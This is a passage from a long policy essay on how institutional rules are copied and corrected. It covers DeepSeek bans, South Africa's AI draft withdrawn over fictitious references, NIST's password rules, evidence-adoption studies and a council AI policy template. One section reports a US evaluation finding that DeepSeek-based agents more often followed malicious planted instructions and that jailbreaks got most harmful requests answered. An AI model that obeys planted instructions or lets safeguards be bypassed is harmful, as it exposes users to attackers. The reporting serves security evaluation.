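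The University of Idaho banned TikTok in 2022 because the governor ordered it to, but it banned DeepSeek without a state ban to obey. An official quoted in The Argonaut's *University of Idaho bans DeepSeek on campus* (2025) cited bans in over a dozen other states and Idaho's requirement that vendors certify that the Chinese government doesn't own or operate them. The university had no such certificate from DeepSeek.

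### What stays in the weights

Running a model privately protects the prompts but doesn't change the answers. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in security as well as performance. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* gives the main figures:

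- **Hijacking.** Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks such as handling email, were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their work if they ran on DeepSeek's R1-0528.
- **Jailbreaking.** DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.
- **Political bias.** DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often.

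How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. Jailbreaking requires a user who wants to misuse the model, which is a bigger worry for a public chatbot than for a tax office with known staff. Hijacking only requires an outsider who can get the agent to read a text. A hijacker can do little with a local model that summarises reports and can't send messages or change files, but the model's summary of a report on Taiwan could still be slanted.

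The bias may also be getting stronger. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites test data showing that R1-0528 was the most tightly controlled DeepSeek model up to that point and gave stock official answers to sensitive questions. The bias can affect technical work too. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that R1's code tended to be less secure when a request contained politically sensitive words, and warns that other companies' models could have similar faults.

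These are reasonable grounds for restricting the weights, but they can justify an order only if it relies on them. NÚKIB discussed censorship but expressly placed it "beyond the justification for this warning". The warning rested largely on data collection, the app's weak security and Chinese law, so its exemption for local models follows from its reasons.

### Was a simple rule good enough?

A government that banned everything called DeepSeek in February 2025 had good reasons. Staff were already installing the app, and nobody can recall a confidential file from a server in China, whereas an excessive ban can be lifted the next day. IT departments can also block a website quickly. Few offices had the hardware to run the full R1 model, so banning the downloadable weights made no difference to most employees.

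The bans made the open model harder for some researchers to study. At Texas A&M, researchers who wanted to study it on a university machine had to use the exception process, which requires approval from the institution's head, according to the Texas A&M University System's *Prohibited Technology FAQs*. The Czech warning exempts research and security testing outright. Restricting access also has a greater downside as the models improve. In 2026 NIST judged DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. V4 scored 90% on a graduate-level science test, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 44% on a software engineering test, compared with 78%. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond DeepSeek* that policy on Chinese open models should start from a detailed understanding of how people deploy them.

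A ban on the app can also be too narrow. NÚKIB included the API because a program from another company may pass data to DeepSeek without the user knowing. Jim Coyle of the security company Lookout told Government Technology, in *Where's DeepSeek Banned?*, that millions of other apps communicate with servers in China. He said governments should block the flow of data rather than single out one or two famous names.

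In April 2025 the Queensland Government replaced its DeepSeek policy with the *Restricted applications, products and web services policy* (2025), a single list of TikTok, DeepSeek and Kaspersky with an exception for legitimate business use. The new policy is tidier and more flexible, but it still doesn't specify whether "DeepSeek" includes a model on the government's own computers. Lack of time is a poor excuse, because South Australia exempted local models in one sentence of a ruling that took effect the day after the federal ban.

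## Policies drafted with AI: South Africa's withdrawn text

Drafters who have a chatbot write or edit a rule can introduce errors even if they copy nothing from another institution. In April 2026 South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy because the reference list cited articles that did not exist.

### Sixteen days in April

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) is an 86-page plan for governing AI across the economy. Its proposals include a national AI commission, an ethics board and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI. Most of the dates below come from the draft itself and from two reports by the government's news agency, SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) and *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). The dates of the events on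 24 and 25 April and of the hearing in May come from Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, and the last date comes from ITWeb (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Cabinet approves the draft for public comment (the official notice also cites a special sitting on 1 April) |
| 10 April | The department publishes it in the Government Gazette, with comments due by 10 June |
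| 24 April | Article One, a civil rights group, writes to the minister about problems in the draft |
| 25 April | The news site News24 reports fictitious sources |
| 26 April | The minister, Solly Malatsi, announces the withdrawal |
| 26 May | Malatsi and his officials answer questions in Parliament |
| 5 June | The government announces that Cabinet has approved the withdrawal |
| 12 June | A notice in the Gazette formally withdraws the draft |

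News24 reporters checked all 67 of the draft policy's references for *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026). One reference cited an "AI Policy Journal" that they could not find. Others cited real journals, so the reporters asked the editors. The managing editor of the South African Journal of Philosophy replied that it had never published the cited article, or anyone with the first author's surname. News24 concluded that at least six references were fictitious but couldn't establish the full number. Of the 67 entries, 28 are comments that companies, public bodies and individuals had submitted on an earlier policy framework, so at least six of the other 39 sources, or 15%, are fictitious.

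The department first told News24 that these were "minor referencing discrepancies" with no effect on the policy's substance. Malatsi then said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and withdrew the document.

### How the references got in

Malatsi said "the most plausible explanation" was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them. At the hearing in May, according to Moonstone, the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told MPs that two suspended officials had admitted using ChatGPT to edit the document without disclosing it. Their admission does not establish that the chatbot invented the references.

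Jordan-Dyani traced the references to a document from Chile, which officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. If the fake references were already in the Chilean document, South Africa copied another country's error. When the committee's chair asked whether this had happened, Jordan-Dyani did not confirm it, because the investigation was still under way.

The references make the Chilean explanation look incomplete. Of the five that News24 printed, four have "South Africa" in the title and the fifth has "Africa", so a Chilean policy document would have had little reason to cite them. A chatbot may have adapted Chilean references to a South African subject or made up new ones. In her essay *Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa’s AI Policy Moment* (2026), Rachel Adams, who took part in consultations on the policy, points out that language models are more likely to invent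 sources on African topics because their training data contain less about them.

DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) took the fake references as a sign that AI had generated the draft. The references don't show this, since officials could have written every provision themselves and used a chatbot only to tidy or extend the bibliography. Whitehead (2026) took the headline *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* from Malatsi's own summary in September.

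Other governments have also published invented references, as have lawyers in court filings. Scroll.in reports that the Trump administration's "Make America Healthy Again" report of May 2025 cited nonexistent studies. Some web addresses in the report contained a tag that often indicates ChatGPT use. Ndlovu (2026), in *The AI policy that AI broke*, mentions similar cases in Australian government reports. Adams notes that governments have usually corrected the references and kept the document, so South Africa's response was unusually severe.

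### A redraft the public can't see

The department has appointed seven unpaid experts to advise on a new version, which its own staff will write. In May it planned to send the draft to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027. By late October the target for Cabinet had slipped to March 2027, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. The text will stay unpublished until Cabinet approves it for comment (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*). In November the officials responsible told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft (Whitehead, 2026, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*), while MPs considered whether the country needed a dedicated AI law.

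Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026) explains that the department based the withdrawn draft on its AI policy framework of August 2024, which still stands and will probably shape the next version. If the draft inherited a mistake from that framework, the next version could repeat it, even with correct references.

### Why this error was easy to find

Outsiders found the fake references in only two weeks because it is easy to check whether a reference exists. Anyone can look up a journal's volume and page numbers without knowing anything about AI, and the journal's editor can settle any remaining doubt. The draft had already passed several stages of review and approval, including Cabinet, but evidently nobody at any stage had checked the references.

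Some references are only partly wrong, which makes them harder to catch. The draft lists the international standard ISO/IEC 20546 under the title "Artificial intelligence — Concepts and terminology", but 20546 is about big data, and the AI vocabulary is in ISO/IEC 22989. A quick search for either the number or the title would find a real standard.

One passage in the draft recommends pilot tests "to create risks" before the government adopts AI policies more widely, but the matching list of measures gives the purpose as "to identify risks", which is obviously what the drafters meant. In one paragraph, a proposed safety institute is to establish "the art of AI safety", and in another it is to advance "the science of AI safety". Software that rewords text by swapping in near-synonyms makes mistakes like these, though a tired editor could make them too.

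A careful reader can spot those without any expertise, but has to know what watermarks do to spot the draft's mistake about them. The draft raises the problem of developers using copyrighted works to train language models, and proposes mandatory watermarks "to protect the rights of developers". A watermark in AI-generated text is a hidden pattern that helps show which system produced it, not whose books the developer used for training. Even a reader who sees that the measure doesn't fit the problem can't ask a journal editor for a ruling, and the drafters could always reply that they had meant something else.

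Public consultation is one of the few ways to find such mistakes, because it brings in readers who know the technology. The withdrawal ended the consultation 45 days early. Malatsi told MPs that much of the policy's substance had not been "widely contested" before the scandal, as Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy*. But the public had only two weeks to read 86 pages before then, so the lack of wide opposition is weak evidence that the substance was sound.

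### What the draft borrowed

The drafters acknowledged several foreign models. They took some inspiration from the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to risk, and quoted a long passage of principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They wanted start-up programmes like Singapore's and cited a Canadian innovation fund as an example. DLA Piper also names the EU and OECD texts as sources, along with UNESCO's principles on AI ethics. The draft is still more than a copy of these models. Adams considers much of it very good and praises how closely it ties AI to South Africa's constitution and history of inequality.

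The draft probably borrows from other sources without acknowledging them. It bases responsible AI on six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft has used the same six principles, in the same order, since 2018. The drafters may have got the list from the company's South African arm, which had commented on the 2024 framework. They could also have got it from Microsoft's website, another government's policy, or a chatbot.

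The draft's structure also has a probable source. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard compared 36 sets of AI principles and sorted their contents into eight themes. Seven of the eight appear among the draft's 14 "strategic building blocks". "Safety and Security", "Professional Responsibility" and "Human Control of Technology" have the same names, and the other four have similar ones. The Harvard study is not in the draft's reference list, and the drafters may have taken the themes from another document, but seven matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

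These borrowings are harmless, since a list of virtues can hardly be technically wrong. But they show how easily outside material can enter a national policy without citation, while most attention goes to the listed sources.

The expert panel could look deeper, since Mzekandaba reports that it is to assess the draft's policy positions, its evidence and its "alignment with international best practice". Checking for alignment with foreign frameworks would not catch a wrong assumption that the draft shares with them. The panel must also recommend real publications to replace the fictitious ones. Finding a source for a position that officials have already taken is a poor way to test whether it is right, although the panel may also recommend removing the position.

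### Many drafters, one chatbot

Two institutions can end up with similar policies without seeing each other's if both ask a chatbot to write one. The School of Government at the University of North Carolina tried this for its blog, Coates' Canons, by asking ChatGPT for an AI use policy for a local government in the state. The result had 28 sections, many of them redundant. It also contained decisions that the local government should have made, such as which uses of AI to allow or prohibit and how risky each one was.

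A clerk who starts from such a draft may not notice that these are decisions, because they look like standard wording. Deleting one also feels riskier than leaving it in. A published template has the same problem, but it has an author whom other towns can ask about a strange clause.

The School of Government describes a single draft from a single model, so its test doesn't show that another town would get the same decisions, but there are good reasons to expect very similar ones. Language models favour likely wording, so they tend to produce the clauses that appeared most often in the policies they learned from. Developers then train them towards answers that people rate highly, which tends to narrow the range of answers. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text. A chatbot that searches the web may find and adapt a popular template, which the clerk would then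 be copying without having seen it.

Experiments have found this sameness in other kinds of writing. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared models with people on standard creativity tests and found that the models' answers were much more alike than the people's.

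AI can also make people's own writing more alike. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States write about topics such as food and festivals, with or without suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western styles of writing. A South African official who edits with ChatGPT might likewise move towards American or European ideas of what an AI policy contains, even without reading another country's policy.

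None of these experiments tested institutional policies, which are longer and pass through lawyers and committees. Writing a metaphor also gives a model far more freedom than drafting a policy, and human drafters working under the same law would produce fairly similar policies anyway. Judging by these experiments, chatbots probably make policies more similar, but the size of the effect is unknown.

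If they do, errors will spread differently. In the earlier example of 101 universities voting on a rule, the majority was almost never wrong because each university relied on its own trial. Suppose all 101 ask the same chatbot, which gives everyone the same answer and is right 70% of the time, as often as a single trial. The majority is then wrong 30% of the time, yet each university could truthfully report that it reached its view without consulting the others.

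Chatbots also make shared errors weaker evidence of copying, because a chatbot can give the same odd phrase or invented article to many drafters. If the "AI Policy Journal" turned up in another country's policy, that country's drafters might have copied South Africa's text or asked the same model a similar question. Researchers could test the second explanation by sending a typical drafting request several hundred times to the models in use at the time and counting how often the error appeared. If it never did, copying would again be the better explanation.

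## A completed precedent: password rules from 2003 to 2025

Most of the mistaken AI rules described so far are only a few years old, so nobody knows yet how long they will take to correct. Password rules are an older case, and their correction is nearly complete. For years, many universities, hospitals and government agencies required people to mix capitals, digits and symbols in their passwords and change them every few months. These rules are usually blamed on an eight-page appendix that Bill Burr, a manager at the US standards agency NIST, wrote in 2003. NIST published it in 2004 as part of Special Publication 800-63, a guideline for federal agencies on checking the identity of people who use their online services. NIST advised against both rules in 2017 and prohibited them in 2025.

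### How Burr estimated a password's strength

The guideline limited the chance that an attacker who knew only a username could guess the password by repeatedly trying to log in. At the second of its four security levels, the limit was 1 in 16,384 over the password's lifetime. Agencies therefore needed an estimate of how hard passwords were to guess. The appendix measured this in bits of entropy, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. For a random password of l characters from an alphabet of b characters, the entropy is

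H = log₂(bˡ).

Eight random characters from the 94 on a keyboard have about 52.4 bits. People don't choose at random, so Burr used a different method for the passwords they make up:

1. Count 4 bits for the first character, 2 bits for each of the next seven, 1.5 bits for each of the ninth to twentieth, and 1 bit for each one after that.
2. Add 6 bits if the system requires both capitals and characters that aren't letters.
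3. Add up to 6 bits if the system rejects passwords found in a dictionary of at least 50,000 common ones.

An eight-character password thus has 18 bits, or 30 with both bonuses.

The figures for single characters came from experiments published in 1951, in which the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of an English text. The appendix acknowledged that it was "a big assumption" to treat passwords like English prose. NIST wanted data on real passwords, but administrators were reluctant to share it. Burr also foresaw that people would satisfy a mixed-character rule by putting a capital at the start and a symbol at the end, or by writing "$" for "s". He warned that forcing passwords to look random would backfire because people would write them down.

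In an interview published in August 2017, Burr said he regretted much of what he had done, according to Reilly's *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong* (2017). The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong* reports that he had looked for empirical data, found none, and been under pressure to finish. Alphr's *Much of what I did, I regret* adds that most of his advice came from a white paper written in the 1980s.

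### The 90-day rule that wasn't there

The appendix didn't recommend changing passwords every 90 days, although Reilly and Alphr both report that it did. Its examples of systems with forced changes use intervals of two years and ten years. It didn't require mixed characters either, since an agency could accept any password with a high enough estimated strength. Both outlets were reporting on Burr's interview with the Wall Street Journal, so the mistake probably spread from there or from Burr's own memory of what he had written.

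The rules are older than the appendix. Singer, Anderson and Farrow (2013), in *Rethinking Password Policies*, traced regular password changes to a time when an attacker with a stolen password file could hope to try every possible password. A 1985 Defense Department guideline therefore gave formulas relating a password's length to its lifetime. The requirement for mixed characters came later, in an update to Microsoft's Windows NT. Windows 2000 made passwords expire after 42 days by default, and Microsoft suggested 30, 60 or 90 days where security was a concern. Singer and colleagues found no justification for any of these intervals. If an attacker learns a password at a random moment in a 90-day period, it will work for another 45 days on average, long enough to read someone's email.

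An organisation could therefore get the rules from its software without anyone reading NIST's guideline. But the guideline's Appendix A did circulate, and Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005) explained its approach to government readers. In December 2011, a member of a mailing list on identity checks, used by American universities, had lost a spreadsheet for calculating password strength. In messages titled *Password scheme design tool*, Morgan (2011) pointed the list to Appendix A, and Woodbeck (2011) attached a copy of NIST's calculator, which the agency had taken off its website a couple of years earlier.

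### From "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2"

Suppose an employee's password is "Pa55word!1", an example from the Journal's article. Burr's method gives it 21 bits for its ten characters and 6 more for the rule on mixed characters. The total, 27 bits, is equivalent to a random choice among 134 million passwords. When the password expires, she changes it to "Pa55word!2", which also scores 27 bits. An attacker who knows the old password would probably guess the new one on the first or second try.

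Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, measured how often this happens. They obtained encrypted passwords from 10,374 defunct accounts at the University of North Carolina, whose users included students, staff and employees of its hospitals. The university had required every password to contain a letter, a digit and a symbol, and to be changed every three months. The researchers cracked enough passwords to study 7,752 of the accounts. For each account, a program tried to turn an old password into a later one through small changes, such as replacing "tar!heel1" with "tar!heel2" or moving a symbol to the front. The most successful single change was replacing a 1 with a 2.

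The program applied up to three changes in a row and found the later password for 41% of accounts, in less than three seconds on average when it succeeded. That assumes an attacker can make unlimited guesses, for example against a stolen file encrypted with the new password. A login page that locks after a few failures is harder to attack, but five guesses were still enough for 13% of accounts.

Expiry did stop this program in the other 59%, although a better program might have broken more. The share broken might also be lower across all 10,374 accounts, since the researchers had to leave out those where they couldn't crack a suitable password. They had no similar accounts without forced changes, so they couldn't test whether expiry made people choose weaker passwords. Even so, the benefit was much smaller than the rule implied, and expiry also burdened users. Singer and colleagues cite a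 study of Federal Aviation Administration staff, some of whom had as many as 20 passwords with different rules. Staff coped by writing passwords down, sharing them with colleagues and staying logged in.

### Why universities were stricter than banks

Florêncio and Herley (2010), in *Where Do Security Policies Come From?*, compared the password policies of 75 websites. They calculated the weakest password each site would accept as

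minimum strength = N × log₂C,

where N is the shortest length allowed and C is the number of characters in the smallest set allowed. A site that accepts six digits scores 6 × log₂10, or 19.9 bits. The median was 19.9 bits for commercial (.com) sites, 31.0 for banks and brokerages, 43.7 for universities and 47.6 for government sites. Every site listed as forcing regular changes belonged to a university or a government body. The tax service required a new password every 90 days and the National Institutes of Health every 60.

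Greater danger didn't explain why some sites had stricter password rules. Fidelity managed $1.4 trillion and accepted six-digit passwords. PayPal was the site that fraudsters imitated most often, yet it required only 26.6 bits of password strength, compared with 52.7 at USAJobs, the government's job site. Competition for users did predict more lenient rules. The median requirement was 19.9 bits where people could easily go elsewhere and 41.5 where they couldn't. A shop that annoys its customers at login loses sales, but a university doesn't lose students when they get locked out of their accounts.

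Florêncio and Herley suggest that universities and agencies may also have followed their peers or official guidelines, but they didn't test this. Their main explanation accounts better for why strict rules survived than for where they came from. They also note that an administrator whose policy is strong enough to stop attacks can't tell how much stricter it is than necessary. Organizations sometimes tightened their rules even when the evidence indicated a different problem. After a thief took 32 million unencrypted passwords from the website RockYou, the company began requiring longer passwords with mixed characters, although the thief had obtained strong passwords as easily as weak ones.

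### "Should not" becomes "shall not"

NIST took a long time to correct its password rules. Its *Guide to Enterprise Password Management* (2009) acknowledged that password expiry frustrated users, but it was still a draft when the agency retired it in April 2016. Britain's cybersecurity agency published new advice in 2015, and Bentham's Gaze, a security research blog, notes that NIST's 2017 revision gave largely the same advice. SANS, a security training organisation, credited campaigners and researchers including Herley with the change.

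In its revised guideline, NIST (2017) wrote that systems "SHOULD NOT" require mixed character types or periodic password changes, but had to force a change if there was evidence that someone had compromised the password. In its FAQ, NIST explained that people who expect to change a password soon tend to choose a weaker one, and often change it by just increasing a number in it.

In NIST's terminology, "should not" is a recommendation and "shall not" is a prohibition. The new guideline used "should not", so a bank could keep its 90-day rule without violating it. The consultancy Secure Ideas (2018) pointed out the difference between the two terms, and VACB Community Banker (2019) warned bankers about it.

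NIST removed that option in a revision of *Digital Identity Guidelines*, published in final form on 31 July 2025 after public drafts in December 2022 and August 2024 (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025, publication record). Under the revised guideline, systems "SHALL NOT" impose either rule. Private organisations can still ignore it unless a contract or regulator requires them to follow it.

Summaries of the new version already simplify it. BNN, an accounting firm, writes in *Updated Password Guidance from NIST* that NIST recommends at least 15 characters for passwords people create. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* requires 15 characters only for passwords used alone, and allows eight if the user also needs a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

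### Auditors, insurers and card companies

An administrator who accepted NIST's advice in 2017 often still had to meet someone else's requirements. The payment-card industry's security standard, which binds businesses that handle card data, required a new password every 90 days. Its 2022 version exempted accounts with a second proof of identity and allowed continuous risk checks instead for other accounts, but it still required both letters and digits. This coercive pressure came from people who were slower to change than the agency whose name was attached to the rule.

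Auditors can also preserve an old rule because an expiry setting is easy to check. They look for a number in a configuration file, and if it is missing, they record a finding that the administrator has to explain. Microsoft removed expiry from its recommended Windows settings in 2019, partly so that organisations could choose their own interval, or none, without contradicting its guidance. Insurers can also preserve the rule when they ask applicants about their security controls, but there is little public evidence of how often this happened. SC Magazine reported that security staff attached to the old standards had held up the change within their own organisations.

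### How many websites changed

Five years after NIST's reversal, Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan tested the rules for new passwords at 120 of the most popular websites (*Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices*, 2022). Only 13% followed all the relevant advice from research, and 45% still required particular kinds of character. In Florêncio and Herley's 2010 data, only two of the 15 busiest sites had required more than one kind. The samples differ, but the rule may have become more common on large commercial sites while researchers were discrediting it. On their project website (*Password Policies*, Princeton University), Lee and colleagues suggest that some companies may keep such rules as "security theater", because they make users feel safe.

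The study also found that 75% of the sites failed to block the most common passwords. Burr's method had given a dictionary check up to 6 bits of entropy, as much as a mixed-character rule, and NIST made such a check compulsory in 2017. The dictionary check therefore seems to have spread less widely than the mixed-character rule, although only the check was sound advice in 2004.

A much larger automated survey, *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale* (2023), found that 42.1% of sites met the lowest level of NIST's 2004 guidance and 16.7% matched its 1985 recommendations. A site can match a standard its owners have never read, so these figures don't establish loyalty to old advice, as Help Net Security's *Many popular websites still cling to password creation policies from 1985* suggests. About 12% of sites accepted a single-character password. The researchers' own Georgia Tech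 summary, of the same title as the paper, attributes many of these policies to the default settings of the software used to build the sites.

Both studies tested the rules for creating accounts on public websites. They didn't measure forced password changes or the policies that universities and hospitals apply to their own staff, so it remains unclear how widely NIST's correction was adopted where the old rules were strictest.

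### How far the comparison goes

Qualifications disappeared in the password case much as they did in the AI cases. Burr gave a rough estimate and warned readers about its weaknesses, but many institutions ended up with a fixed requirement and no warning. Long Beach's warning about records requests likewise lacked the "could" that San José had added months earlier. In both cases, correcting the source did not change other institutions' texts.

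But NIST had advantages that nobody correcting AI rules has. It had issued the original advice, so its reversal carried unusual weight. No single body has that position for AI rules in universities, courts and hospitals. Researchers also later got the evidence Burr had lacked, from defunct accounts and from leaks such as RockYou's. That evidence stayed relevant because it was mostly about how people choose passwords.

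The password case differs from that of AI-writing detectors mainly in how slowly the facts changed. In a 1999 survey cited by Zhang and colleagues, half of the respondents said they linked their passwords through a common element, some as simple as "name1", "name2" and "name3". The North Carolina accounts showed the same habit between 2004 and 2009, and NIST was still describing it after 2017. An administrator who had ignored the research for ten years could therefore adopt its conclusions and still be right. The claim that AI-writing detectors are unreliable was once a reasonable summary, but within about three years it was false for the best products. NIST took 13 years to advise against the password rules and another eight to prohibit them. At that pace, a 2026 correction about what AI detectors can do would become official advice in 2039 and a firm rule in 2047.

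## What corrects a copied error, and what institutions can manage

NIST reversed its password advice after researchers had gathered evidence against it, so institutions might also fix their AI rules when shown good evidence. Nobody seems to have checked whether they do. Two large studies of local government, neither about AI, tested something similar by following up on whether officials had acted on research results.

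### Cities that ignored their own results

The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation, helps governments test small changes to their letters and emails. In a typical trial with an American city, some people with unpaid traffic fines got the usual letter and others got a simpler one. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2023), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed up 73 such trials in 30 cities, run mostly between 2015 and 2019, by asking each city department whether it had used the new wording after the trial.

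The departments had adopted the new version in 20 cases, or 27%. They adopted 30% of the versions that had produced a statistically significant improvement and 25% of those that had produced none, so the strength of the evidence made little difference. Adoption depended instead on whether the city had already been sending the letter before the trial. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of 21 cases (67%) for existing letters and 6 of 52 (12%) for new ones. Researchers, government workers and others who forecast the results had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, not 55.

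DellaVigna and colleagues blame organisational inertia for this. A department that already posts a letter has someone whose job is to post it, and changing the wording costs almost nothing. A new letter goes out again only if somebody decides to send it. Forgetfulness doesn't seem to be the cause, since 14 of the 15 staff contacts who mentioned their trial's result remembered it correctly. When asked what would help most, city employees ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

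The researchers could not choose at random which letters were new, so officials may have believed more in the established ones. But the gap was just as large between trials in the same city. If AI rules behave similarly, a correction that changes one sentence of an existing policy has a fair chance of being adopted, but one that needs a new procedure, such as testing a detector every term, has a poor chance. AI policies are at a disadvantage compared with letters because they can stay on a website for years without anyone having a reason to reread them, whereas somebody opens the file for a payment reminder every time the city sends it.

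### Forty-five minutes with a mayor

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on whether it helps to tell the person in charge about research findings. The sample was 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. About 38% of those invited came. Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

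In the group without invitations, 32% did. Attending the session raised the figure by an estimated 10.3 points, with a margin of error from roughly zero to 21. Most invited mayors did not attend, so the invitation itself raised the figure by only about 4 points. Tax officials who had not been at the convention also had more accurate beliefs about the letters if their mayor had attended, so the information had spread within the town hall.

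These results are compatible with the American ones. The American cities all had evidence, and its strength hardly affected what they did, whereas the Brazilian experiment compared mayors who were offered evidence with mayors who weren't. Delivering a correction to a person with authority may therefore do more good than spending another year making it more convincing. However, Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a bare recommendation from the same trusted hosts might have worked equally well. They also chose a cheap and uncontroversial policy. Persuading a university to give up a detector it has paid for, or a court to withdraw its own order, would probably be harder.

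### One template or a hundred drafts

Suppose 100 councils write their AI policies independently, and each policy has a 20% chance of including a certain false claim. On average 20 councils will include it, and the number will nearly always be between 10 and 30. Suppose instead that experts write a single template with only a 5% chance of containing the claim, and all 100 councils adopt it unchanged. The expected number of mistaken councils falls from 20 to 5, but there is a 95% chance that none are wrong and a 5% chance that all 100 are. With separate drafting, the chance that all 100 would be wrong is about 1 in 10⁷⁰.

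If each mistaken policy does the same amount of harm, the template has a quarter of the expected harm of separate drafting. But 100 identical mistakes may do more than 100 times the harm of one, because comparing policies no longer exposes the mistake and no neighbouring council can show that another rule works. If harm grows with the square of the number of mistaken councils, the expected harm is 416 for separate drafting (20², plus a variance of 16) and 500 for the template (5% of 100²), so the template no longer has an advantage.

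The template regains the advantage if corrections reach the councils that adopted it. Suppose its drafters find the mistake and 67% of the councils copy the fix, the rate at which American cities changed letters they were already sending. Then 33 councils still have the mistake, and the expected harm falls to about 54. If only 12% copy the fix, the rate at which the cities adopted new letters, 88 councils keep the mistake and the expected harm is still 387. People can correct separately drafted policies too, but somebody has to find each of the 20 mistakes and write to each council.

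The percentages here are invented. Real drafting is also less independent than in the example, because committees read the same news and may ask the same chatbot, so separate drafting is riskier than the figure of 416 indicates. Either way, much of a template's value depends on what its authors do after publishing it.

### How far Socitm's correction travelled

Socitm, a British association for public-sector technology workers, published a template for councils in 2023 with ALGIM, its New Zealand counterpart. The template, *Sample corporate policy for the use of generative artificial intelligence*, forbids staff to enter confidential or personal information into a generative AI tool "as information may enter the public domain". A clause on legal compliance repeats the claim. Neither clause distinguishes a free chatbot from a product the council buys under a contract that restricts what the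 vendor does with the data.

Socitm fixed this in version two, published in May 2026. It removed the claim about the public domain and now allows staff to process private data in tools the council has authorised for that purpose. But a council that checks only the change log won't learn that the claim was withdrawn, because the log describes the two sections that contained it only as renamed and expanded. The log also lists 21 new sections, so a council that wants only the correction has to search for it.

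Councils have little incentive to search. Socitm's *Policy for the use of generative artificial intelligence* says in a note on versions that using the original "remains entirely acceptable". This spares small councils a rewrite, and most of the old text is still sound, but it also allows councils to keep a claim that Socitm has since dropped.

Some councils had already corrected the claim, with mixed results. HCC's *AI Technologies Policy* (2024) states that data entered into the council's two licensed tools is not used for training and is not considered to enter the public domain. Carmarthenshire County Council's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the warning to public tools. Ceredigion County Council's *Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2025) corrects the confidentiality rule, which now covers only public tools, but makes the clause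 under "Risks" worse by changing "Data entered into GenAI" to "Data entered into AI", which extends the warning to every kind of AI. The policy still names Bard, about 20 months after Google renamed it.

Edinburgh's policy, Brown's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy* (2026), shares much of the template's wording. It also limits the warning to public tools such as ChatGPT. The template warns that information "may" enter the public domain, but Edinburgh's policy says it "would then be accessible" there. This is false of an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, which OpenAI stores but does not publish.

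Corrections can also flow back to a template. Socitm consulted several existing policies for version two of its template, including those of Kent and Dorset, and it lists both councils among those that had used or adapted version one. This is a good way to collect improvements, but if Kent's policy and the new template agree on something, they may not be independent sources.

Version two also contains mistakes. It dates Britain's Human Rights Act to 1988 instead of 1998, an error that could help researchers trace copies. More seriously, one passage requires staff to review all AI outputs before using them, while another allows periodic checks for low-risk work because reviewing everything may be impractical. A council that adopts both passages must decide which applies.

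### How often a rule needs rereading

Great Yarmouth Borough Council's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) large language models*, a draft policy from August 2025, repeats both of the template's original clauses almost word for word. It gives its next review date as August 2028. A simple model shows the effect that a 36-month review interval can have.

Suppose that each technical claim in a policy has the same chance of becoming false every month, however old it is. If r is that rate, the chance that a claim is still true t months after a review is e^(−rt). Averaging this over an interval of T months and subtracting the result from 1 gives the average share of claims that are outdated:

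share outdated = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT).

If a claim lasts 18 months on average, r is 1/18. The table compares this with medicine, where claims last longer. *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline*, a study of how to keep medical advice current, cites research finding that about 20% of recommendations in clinical guidelines were out of date within three years. If recommendations go out of date at a constant rate, they last 13.4 years on average.

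| Review every | Reviews in six years | Outdated if claims last 18 months | Outdated if claims last 13.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
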